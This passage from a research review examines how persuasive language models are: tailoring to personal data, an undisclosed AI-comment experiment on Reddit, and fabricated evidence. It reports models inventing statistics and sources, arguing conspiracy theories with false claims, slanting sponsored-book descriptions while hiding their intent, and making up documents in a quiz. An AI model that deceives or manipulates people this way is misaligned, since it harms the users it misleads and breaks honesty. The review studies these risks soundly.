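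The first study had 658 participants, and the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioral science. The model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and the students' posts received 12.7%. Tailored posts brought in no more money than generic ones, whether the model or the students wrote them.

For the second study, with 642 new participants, the researchers made the task easier for the human writers. They recruited 164 members of the public to write for their own demographic group and promised $10 to the writers of the ten most successful posts. The model's posts were the same as before and still did better, with 13.3% of the bonus compared with 10.5% for the human posts. This time tailoring helped. Tailored posts averaged 13.7% and generic ones 11.1%. The amounts are tiny, since 1% of the bonus is a tenth of a cent.

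Neither study found a detectable difference between tailoring's effect on donations to the model's posts and its effect on donations to the human posts. Participants' likes and dislikes, however, suggest that tailoring helped the human posts more. In both studies, tailored human posts got a better response than generic ones, while the model's tailored and generic posts did about equally well. This may be because the model's generic posts were already popular and had less room to improve. On a scale from −1 (all dislikes) to 1 (all likes), they scored 0.65 in the second study, compared with 0.34 for generic human posts.

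In the second study, the model's score for likes fell from 0.65 for generic posts to 0.46 for posts written for the wrong group, while people's posts for the wrong group did no worse than their generic ones. The model evidently used the profile more than the human writers did, and readers noticed when it didn't fit. But the correct profile brought the model almost no extra likes, so using the profile more did not make it much more persuasive.

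### Why the results differ

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. In the debates, having personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive by about 6 points, converted roughly to a 0-to-100 scale, with a range from just below zero to about 12. Among the single political messages, tailored ones did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, with a range from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The 0.43-point gain in the 2025 experiments falls within both ranges, so all three results are compatible with a real gain of about half a point. A small experiment can detect a gain of that size only if chance makes it look much larger.

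The format could also matter. Hackenburg and Margetts thought that tailoring might work better in a conversation than in a single message, but the gain was still small when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in conversations. This may be because people reveal what matters to them as they talk, so a profile gives the model little that it wouldn't soon learn anyway. In the GPT-4 debates, the model had to write its opening before reading anything from its opponent, who was defending an assigned side. Personal data may have been more useful there because the conversation revealed so little about the opponent.

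Conversation made a larger difference than the profile. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Some of the advantage may come from the model adapting to the person, but a conversation also contains more text and claims.

Another possibility is that researchers have been using the wrong data. Most studies rely on opinions or demographics, but *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that personality traits or moral values would be more useful. This fits the positive results of Matz and colleagues. However, the models in the 2025 experiments gained very little from having people's opinions on the issue and their reasons, which seem at least as relevant as a personality score. ChatGPT and Claude can also use information from earlier conversations, so in ordinary use they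 may have far more information about someone than a short survey provides. None of these experiments tested a persuader with that kind of history.

Tailoring also adds less when the generic message is strong. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from tailoring over a well-written generic message. If the generic message is weak, almost any change might improve it.

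The studies also measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which is only a proxy for persuasion, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

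### The Reddit experiment

All of these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this by testing models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. They describe the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, which gives three randomly assigned conditions:

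- Generic comments came from models that saw only the post.
- Personalized comments came from models that also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

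For each post, the software generated 16 candidate comments and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winner for harmful content.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The inferred personal data made almost no visible difference. If the conditions were about the same size, the one-percentage-point gap is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or loss. Even without personal data, the models' generic comments earned deltas about six times as often as the human baseline.

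That human baseline covers all direct replies to posts on the forum, including careless ones, while each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. A fairer comparison is with individual users who commented regularly and had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic comments did better than about 96% of these users, and the personalized comments did better than about 98%. The researchers also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061 posts. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, dropping those posts would make the models look more persuasive.

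The users had not consented to the experiment and did not know about it. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users were angry and the moderators complained to the university. The researchers then decided not to publish the results formally, so the figures come from an abstract that never became a full, peer-reviewed paper.

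### Tailoring or better arguments in general?

The models' advantage over people seems to come mostly from arguing in ways that don't depend on personal details. GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than human writers whether or not the posts were tailored, and the generic comments on Reddit did almost as well as the personalized ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, the models' lead over elite debaters was more than ten times the 0.43 points that personal data added in 2025.

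The GPT-4 debates are the main evidence that personal details help models more than people, because GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it had its opponents' details. It may have been somewhat more persuasive without them too, but the experiment was too small to tell. GPT-4 is also much older than the models in the expert-persuader experiments, and its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at a time. With so little room for evidence, choosing an argument that suited the opponent may have mattered more than it does for a model that can make dozens of claims.

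## How often do persuaders make things up, and does it work?

Language models that try to persuade people often make false claims even when nobody tells them to lie. In the largest set of experiments, about one claim in five was inaccurate. There is little evidence that false claims help on ordinary policy questions, where a persuader can find facts for either side. False claims seem to help a model argue for a conspiracy theory, which has few facts to support it.

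Some persuaders make false claims because they were told to invent evidence, and others because they were told to persuade and given no instruction about truth. A persuader can also mislead using only true statements, by choosing which facts to mention.

### How researchers check the claims

A single conversation can contain dozens of claims, so researchers use models to check them. One model extracts the specific factual claims from each message. If a persuader writes that France banned phones in schools in 2018 and that every sensible parent supports a ban, the model extracts the first statement but not the second, which is an opinion. A model with web search then looks for evidence on each claim and scores the claim.

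For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and counted anything above 50 as accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) added a step that discarded vague generalities, truisms and value judgments. They kept about 12 relevant claims out of about 35 per conversation, and counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40. A claim that scored 45 would be inaccurate in the first study but not false in the second, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

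In the 2025 experiments, the automated scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' scores. This shows that the two sets of scores ranked claims in a similar order, but not that they agreed on how many claims were inaccurate. An automated checker that scored every claim 15 points too low would have the same correlation but would count many more claims as inaccurate.

The method has other weaknesses:

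- The search may find nothing. An invented survey leaves no trace online, but neither do some genuine figures from obscure reports.
- No search can show whether a persuader's aunt really waited nine hours in an emergency department. People tell personal stories more often than models do, so automated checks probably miss more of their inventions.
- The checker may share the persuader's mistakes. In the 2025 experiments, an OpenAI model checked the claims of several other OpenAI models, although the web search should have reduced this problem.
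- True claims can add up to a misleading case, which a check of one claim at a time won't detect.

### Telling a model to invent evidence

In 2024, Anthropic researchers compared several ways of having models write short persuasive texts, including a deceptive prompt. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that the most persuasive method in that study was to tell the model to use fabricated facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and that leading models using deception could outperform human writers. But this instruction also calls for more figures and sources. The texts may have been persuasive because they were full of specific evidence, and true evidence might have worked equally well.

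Timm and colleagues then tested invented statistics in conversation. Each of 33 people completed six trials. In four, they debated GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on subjects such as space tourism, always defending their existing opinion. In the other two, they read a short text by a crowd worker or by the model. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each trial.

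For the trials with invented statistics, the prompt told the model to use realistic-looking figures with sources, and allowed it to make them up if real ones did not exist. A combined version used three copies of the model for each reply: one suggested an approach based on the participant's job, education, personality and other details, another supplied statistics to match, and the third wrote the reply. In one debate, this version made up a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of social media users said moderation led to healthier discussion.

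| Condition | Moved toward the side argued for | Average shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text by a person | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| Text by the model | 45.9% | 0.72 |
| Debate, no set strategy | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Debate, invented statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate, personal details | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate, both | 51.0% | 1.15 |

Timm and colleagues emphasize the gap between the combined version (51%) and the human texts (32%). With 33 participants, those percentages represent about 17 and 11 people. Each percentage in the table is uncertain by about 17 points either way. If the two figures were independent, the 19-point difference between them would be uncertain by about 24 points either way, so chance could explain it.

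The comparison also isn't a fair test of making things up, because one side is a three-round debate and the other is a single text. The model's own text, written without any instruction to make things up, already shifted the views of 46% of readers. The human text produced a larger average shift than every condition except the combined one, because a few readers changed their minds a great deal.

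Invented statistics alone worked almost exactly as well as no strategy. Timm and colleagues suggest that the model chose statistics that didn't suit the listener. When one participant wanted companies to be more open about their effects on the climate, the model responded with figures on how much reporting those effects would cost the companies. The researchers think the combined version did better because its statistics suited the listener, but in that version the model also planned each reply. No condition used only genuine statistics, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that the figures were false.

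In one part of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to persuade people with either information or fabricated information. The model was 0.7 percentage points less persuasive when told to fabricate, a difference that chance could explain. The published p-value implies a range from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so any benefit from the instruction to fabricate was probably very small.

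However, the instruction raised the measured share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either the model mostly ignored the instruction or the checker missed many of its inventions. The test therefore shows that telling this model to fabricate did not help, but it does not show what would happen if half of the model's claims were false.

### False claims that nobody asked for

Most of the models in the 2025 experiments had no instruction to lie, but 19% of all the claims scored 50 or below. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5.

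Among open-source models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. The large commercial models did not follow this pattern, which suggests their accuracy depended heavily on how the companies trained them after they had first learned from text.

Telling models to persuade with facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness the most, but it also made them less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third. GPT-4.5's accuracy with the facts-and-evidence prompt was therefore 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so these percentages are not fixed properties of a model.

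Changes in training show a similar but less consistent pattern:

| Comparison | Change in persuasion (pp) | Change in share of accurate claims (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with a reward model, against without | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained on successful conversations, against without | +0.3 | +4.9 |

The reward model, which picks the most promising of several possible replies, raised persuasion and lowered accuracy slightly. Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made the Llama models more accurate without any clear change in persuasion. So persuasion and accuracy don't have to move in opposite directions, although they usually did.

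This pattern has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because someone who makes up a fact can fit it to the argument. Or models might become persuasive by making more claims of every kind, and get more of them wrong as a result. For example, a model that has already used the best-known facts about phones in schools may use figures it has learned less reliably.

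Hackenburg and colleagues favor the second explanation. Across all their conditions, persuasion did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims once they accounted for the total number of claims. The result of the instruction to fabricate is consistent with this.

A model that used every successful technique together would make an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five, and seven inaccurate ones instead of one. The number of inaccurate claims grows faster proportionally, but the model still adds more accurate claims than inaccurate ones (about 11 versus six). These additional accurate claims could account for the extra persuasion.

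### Accuracy in models and people

In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others far less accurate, so models as a class are neither more nor less truthful than people on this measure.

A model can make more false claims than a person even when a smaller share of its claims are false, because it makes so many more of them. A model that makes 37 claims in a conversation and gets 5% wrong makes about two false claims, while a debater who makes three and gets 30% wrong makes about one. The model also gives people far more true information.

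Persuadees seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Afterwards, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Persuadees' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.05, because random errors in fact-checking push a correlation toward zero. If a person makes only three claims, one mistake by the checker changes the share rated inaccurate by 33 percentage points. Even so, only a lot of error could hide a strong relationship in thousands of conversations.

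Across the 13 averages for groups and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims matters whether or not the claims are accurate.

That conclusion fits the finding that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence for it. Counting accurate claims requires judging whether each claim is accurate, which adds errors that the total count doesn't have. Those errors would make the number of accurate claims a weaker predictor of persuasion, even if only accurate claims persuaded people. Thirteen data points are also a small sample for comparing two such similar predictors.

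If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, persuaders gain little by replacing true claims with false ones. Inventing claims helps when they run out of true ones, but models that can produce dozens of true facts about the minimum wage or the monarchy don't need to invent more.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A persuader with a weak case has more to gain from making things up. Costello and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as one about the moon landing or the September 11 attacks, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false.

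Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. Both models were allowed to invent evidence. Study 3 used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Study 4 used four newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Belief change, arguing for (points) | Belief change, arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
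| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to make things up, it was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o presented several pieces of fabricated evidence.

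GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, mostly didn't argue for a theory when told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half, from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The model remained about as effective at arguing against a theory, so being accurate evidently does little to weaken a persuader whose position is true.

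Some of the loss came from conversations in which the model ended up on the other side. In 14.8% of conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory, and in a sample of these it often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. The effect *e* in the remaining 85.2% follows from the overall average:

0.852 × *e* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55, so *e* ≈ 7.8

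By this rough calculation, about four of the seven lost points come from the model being less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, and about three come from conversations in which it did not. Costello and colleagues similarly report that the model kept 64% of its effect when it followed its instructions. That figure may be too high for a typical theory, because the model was probably more willing to argue for theories with some true evidence behind them.

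The model made about as many relevant claims with the instruction (12.0 per conversation) as without it (12.6), but it persuaded less. Either the content of the claims mattered, or the instruction changed something other than the facts, such as how cautiously the model wrote. This is evidence against the idea that people respond only to the number of claims, at least on subjects where the true facts support the opposite position.

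Studies 2 and 3 recruited their participants separately, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average, so differences between the samples could explain part of the result. But the effect of arguing against a theory was similar in both studies, so the people in Study 3 were not simply harder to persuade.

More false claims did not always mean more persuasion. In Study 2, the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. Of the three newer models that argued for the theories, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and the largest effect, although three models are too few to show a pattern. Some false claims seem to help a weak case, perhaps by providing support that true facts can't, but a larger share has no obvious further effect.

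### Belief, correction and sharing

Participants in Study 1 rated the model that argued for a theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and rated the two as equally unbiased. This fits the evidence that people don't notice false claims. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the models followed their instructions, across all four studies, the overall ratings slightly favored the models that argued against the theories.

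The false beliefs were easy to correct immediately afterwards. Participants read that the model had probably given them false information, then talked to another model that rebutted the specific claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. The belief of the participant with the theory about aircraft trails fell from 99% to 10%. Outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction that addresses everything they have just been told.

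Arguing against a theory also had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In Study 1, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing for one. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for one raised that share by less than nine points with any of the models, and chance could explain each increase. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

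### Misleading without false statements

Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model can mention that a government once ran a secret program but omit that the program had nothing to do with the theory, leaving the reader to infer a connection.

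A shopping experiment shows how models slant their descriptions when selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read e-books choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, either through a search page or by talking to one of five models. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, without telling most participants. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

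With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. When the model displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and when it was instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. The experiment included no human salespeople.

Salvi and colleagues then labelled the persuasive techniques in each book description. Two researchers developed the definitions by reading conversations, and three models applied them to the full set. A technique counted as present only if all three models identified it. These labels closely matched the researchers' own, with a kappa of 0.88.

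One technique, "hard fabrication," is making a positive claim that the catalog shows to be false, such as an inflated rating. A milder technique, "embellishment," is presenting as fact a plausible claim about a book's reception or importance that the catalog can't confirm. Under the instruction to persuade, embellishment was 43 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, compared with a 3-point difference for hard fabrication.

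These figures are differences, so they don't show how many descriptions contained a fabrication. Requiring three models to agree may also have excluded some fabrications. Embellishments aren't necessarily false, either. The catalog came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and a model could easily have learned during training that one of these books had won critical praise. But mentioning such praise mainly for sponsored books is still slanted.

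The models also played down books without a sponsor, which they could do without saying anything false. They added caveats and discouraging remarks 55 points more often for these books, and gave flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

These omissions and caveats were more closely associated with people's choices than embellishment was. People were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if a model discouraged them from every unsponsored book and none of the sponsored ones than if it treated both kinds alike. The corresponding difference for flat descriptions was 18.9 points. Neither embellishment nor fabrication clearly predicted the choice. These associations may not be causal, because a customer who already liked a sponsored book might have led the model to say less about the others.

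Only 22.3% of the people the models tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their intent, that share fell to 14.6%, and the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. The models hid their intent mainly by describing the other books more fully and linking the sponsored ones to the customer's tastes less often.

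## Does a confident tone persuade, and does the effect wear off?

A persuader can sound sure of a claim whether it is true or false. Liu and colleagues think Claude's confident tone may partly explain why it was more persuasive than people in the quiz experiment. But their evidence is a small statistical association, and in the expert-persuader experiments models were more persuasive than people while using fewer emphatic words. There is better evidence that the models' lead in the quiz shrank from question to question, mainly because quiz takers became harder to deceive.

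### The confidence heuristic

People often take a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in the last two, the advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Wake Forest University (2001) reported similar experiments with 24 invented stocks, in which two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

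Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is often sensible, because people who know more about a subject usually have reason to be more certain. But it worked poorly in the quiz experiment, where persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time and could sound equally certain either way.

Quiz takers were more confident in their answers when they had a persuader. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 66.5 when they worked alone, 75.3 with a human persuader and 78.9 with Claude. The persuader's tone may have caused the increase, but so could the reasons or details the persuader gave.

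Human persuaders had an incentive to sound certain too. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found that people who sold advice were overconfident, that their overconfidence helped them sell it, and that competition between sellers made them even more overconfident. The human quiz persuaders were competing for a bonus, yet they hedged more than the models.

### Hedges, boosters and maximizers

To measure how confident the persuaders sounded, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words:

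- Hedges express caution or uncertainty. The list includes "maybe", "probably", "might" and "in my opinion".
- Boosters mark a high degree of something. The 15 on the list include "very", "really", "strongly" and "deeply".
- Maximizers mark the upper extreme of a scale. There are only eight on the list: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately".

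They converted each count into a density, the number of such words per 100 words of the persuader's text. People used hedges about 40% more densely than the models did. The published figures imply roughly 2.1 hedges per 100 words for people and 1.5 for Claude. But Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, so a quiz taker would have seen about one hedge per question from Claude and one every three questions from a person.

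Word lists are also a crude way to measure certainty. For example, "largely" is on both the hedge list and the booster list, and "should" counts as a hedge even in "you should pick this one".

People can also sound completely certain without using any of the listed words, and this doesn't raise their score for maximizers. One human persuader had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*. The persuader claimed that Darwin had sailed on the "terrier", warned the quiz taker against choosing the true answer ("you'll be wrong if you do"), and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain.

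The most surprising omission from Liu and colleagues' published list of maximizers is "definitely", which they give as an example when they discuss their results. In the four sample chats with Claude, Claude used "definitely" five times and none of the eight listed maximizers. If the analysis used the list as published, it missed what may be Claude's most common way of sounding certain.

### What the mediation estimate amounts to

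Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead each kind of word accounted for. This estimate, called the indirect effect, is the product of the first two figures in each row.

| Words | Claude compared with people (per 100 words) | Compliance per extra word per 100 (points) | Indirect effect (points) | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizers | +0.15 | +10.4 | +1.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
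| Boosters | −0.46 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.9 |
| Hedges | −0.60 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

For maximizers, 0.15 × 10.4 is about 1.5 points, or a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point lead. (The share would be 17% to 19% using the mediation models' total lead of 7.9 or 8.8 points.) When Liu and colleagues analyzed all three kinds of words together with word count and emotional tone, the estimate for maximizers barely changed, at 1.4 points, and was the only one of the five estimates they could distinguish from zero.

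The result is unlikely to be pure chance, but it doesn't show cause and effect, as with word count, because nobody randomized the density of maximizers. Persuaders use these words when they agree with someone. For example, when one quiz taker asked "In Germany?", DeepSeek replied "yes totally in germany!" The causation could therefore be reversed, since a quiz taker who is already starting to agree may prompt more maximizers. A persuader with a good supporting fact may also write more emphatically, and the analysis didn't include the number of facts.

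The size of the association also makes it hard to believe that the words themselves have a direct effect. Claude wrote about 700 words over ten questions, so an extra 0.15 maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra word, such as "totally", in the entire quiz. A gain of 1.5 points over ten questions means that about one quiz taker in seven gave one more answer that Claude argued for. More likely, the extra word marks a generally emphatic manner or something else about the chat.

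If an emphatic manner mattered, hedging should have reduced compliance. It didn't, and its estimated effect was slightly positive. Boosters made no difference either, and Claude used them less densely than people did. The only evidence that a confident tone persuades therefore comes from the shortest of the three word lists.

DeepSeek used maximizers more densely than Claude but was less persuasive on the questions they shared, with a compliance rate of 62.6% against Claude's 67.2%. In the analysis, DeepSeek's maximizers account for 1.6 points, close to the figure for Claude. But the part of DeepSeek's effect that didn't run through any of the five features was −4.6 points, so something else in its messages may have put people off. Liu and colleagues present the DeepSeek analysis as a replication of the result for maximizers, but it isn't an independent one. Both analyses compare a model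 with the same human persuaders, so any peculiarity in how those people wrote would affect both.

### The opposite pattern in policy conversations

In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage. The models evidently persuaded people with statements that were neither emphatic nor tentative.

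Models may write in a plain tone by default. While preparing the experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the researchers noticed that a model's responses usually lacked words such as "might" and "possibly", so they used those responses as their neutral version. They then had the model add hedges or definitive wording without changing the content. Testing whether tone causes persuasion in a live conversation would require varying a persuader's wording in the same way.

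A feature can explain the models' lead over people only if models use it more and it goes with more persuasion. In the policy study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models used maximizers (words such as "absolutely") less than people did, so these words can't explain the lead there. Maximizers may still make a message slightly more persuasive.

The two results could both be right if tone matters more for trivia than for policy. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu can judge an answer by little except how sure their partner seems, but someone deciding whether Britain should raise the pension age can weigh reasons, and a partner's certainty doesn't settle what is fair. Palmeira and Heath (2025) offer some support for this idea in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. They found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisors as more expert than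 highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Trivia has definite answers, so certainty should seem appropriate there to nearly everyone, while certainty about a disputed policy may make some people suspicious.

Liu and colleagues could use their existing data to partly test whether tone works mainly on questions with a definite answer. If it does, maximizers should correlate with compliance much more strongly on trivia than on forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix in two weeks, which nobody could know.

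Other differences between the experiments could also explain the conflict. The policy models were told to supply facts, which may have made emphasis less necessary, while the quiz prompt asked for short, casual messages. The debaters and canvassers may also use more emphatic language than crowd workers do. Or the quiz result may be unreliable, because it depends on one short word list and one group of human persuaders, who each wrote about 140 words. At that length, a single maximizer raises the density by 0.7 per 100 words, nearly five times the average difference between Claude and people.

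That last explanation seems at least as likely as a real difference between trivia and policy. Research on advisors gives good reason to think confidence can persuade, but little evidence shows that it explains why models persuade better than people.

### Compliance over ten questions

Liu and colleagues also examined how compliance changed over the quiz by fitting a straight line across its ten questions. Compliance with Claude started about 13 percentage points higher than with human persuaders and fell by about 1.0 point with each further question. Compliance with DeepSeek started about 7 points higher than with humans and fell by about 0.8 points per question. Compliance with human persuaders did not change detectably.

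These small losses per question add up. On these lines, Claude is only about 4 points ahead of people by the tenth question, and DeepSeek is level with them. The lines may not hold for a longer quiz, since the decline might have leveled off.

Nearly all the decline came from questions where the models argued for the wrong answer. The last two columns of the table compare compliance before and after the quiz taker saw through the persuader. Liu and colleagues defined this as keeping at least 80% confidence in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one.

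| Persuader | Change per question, truthful (points) | Change per question, deceptive (points) | Compliance before seeing through a deception | Compliance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 | −1.58 | 72.6% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek v3 | −0.43 | −1.29 | 67.0% | 57.4% |
| People | +0.24 | −0.03 | 60.0% | 59.1% |

The two declines in the models' deceptive persuasion are clear, but chance could explain all the other changes per question. Claude's decline is about 14 points from the first question to the last.

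Quiz takers increasingly rejected Claude's wrong answers while still accepting most of its right ones. This difference suggests that they didn't just stop paying attention. Over the whole quiz, compliance with Claude averaged 89% on truthful questions and 46% on deceptive ones, compared with about 70% and 30% expected from people who ignored the chat. If quiz takers had stopped paying attention, both rates would have fallen towards those baselines by similar amounts.

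### Learned distrust or repetitive phrasing?

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned to discount the models' arguments after catching the models making false claims. This fits the fall in Claude's compliance rate, from about 23 points above the 50% baseline to about 10 points above it. Human persuaders stayed at roughly 10 points above the baseline throughout.

However, the experiment did not randomly assign which quiz takers saw through a deception. Those who did probably knew more, and knowledgeable people are harder to mislead on any question. The "after" questions also came later in the quiz, when compliance with the models was already falling. Knowledgeable quiz takers saw through the human persuaders too, but compliance with them was almost unchanged afterwards, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain the whole drop with Claude.

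If people had come to distrust everything Claude wrote, they should also have rejected its truthful advice, and there is no clear sign that they did. It fits the results better to suppose that catching one false claim makes people examine later claims more closely. This hurts false claims more than true ones, because a persuader defending the right answer can answer questions truthfully. In one chat, Claude argued that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation, and mentioned historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude had to make up a monastery registry that listed the reformer as "Brother Luther".

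The other explanation is that people grew tired of the models' phrasing, or began to recognize it as a sales technique. Liu and colleagues connect this with Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist a message once they notice the tactic behind it.

Simple counts of repeated words don't support this explanation. Claude's vocabulary stayed about equally varied throughout the quiz, although DeepSeek's became slightly less varied. The share of words that a persuader had already used with the same partner rose faster for people (4.1 percentage points per question) than for Claude (3.4), yet people did not lose influence.

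Repeated sentence patterns are a better candidate. The newer Claude model that listed repetitive features found more of them in the models' messages than in people's, though perhaps only because the models wrote more. In the sample chats, for example, Claude dismissed one wrong answer with "isnt even a real painting" and another with "isn't even a real place". A reader could easily notice this pattern, but a count of repeated words would mostly miss it. However, the newer Claude gave one count for each whole conversation, so its counts can't show whether compliance fell as the repetition increased. Claude presumably used the same patterns when arguing for the right answer, so annoyance with them should have reduced truthful compliance as well.

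*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) shows that recognizing tactics can greatly reduce their effect. Participants talked with an AI agent that tried to move them toward a negative belief on one of eight topics. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points toward it on a 0-to-100 scale, but only 3.3 points among those who saw an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat. This supports the general theory but doesn't separate the two explanations, because a warning about manipulation gives people a reason to distrust the agent as well as a way to spot its tactics. Quiz takers also had to notice any tactics without such help.

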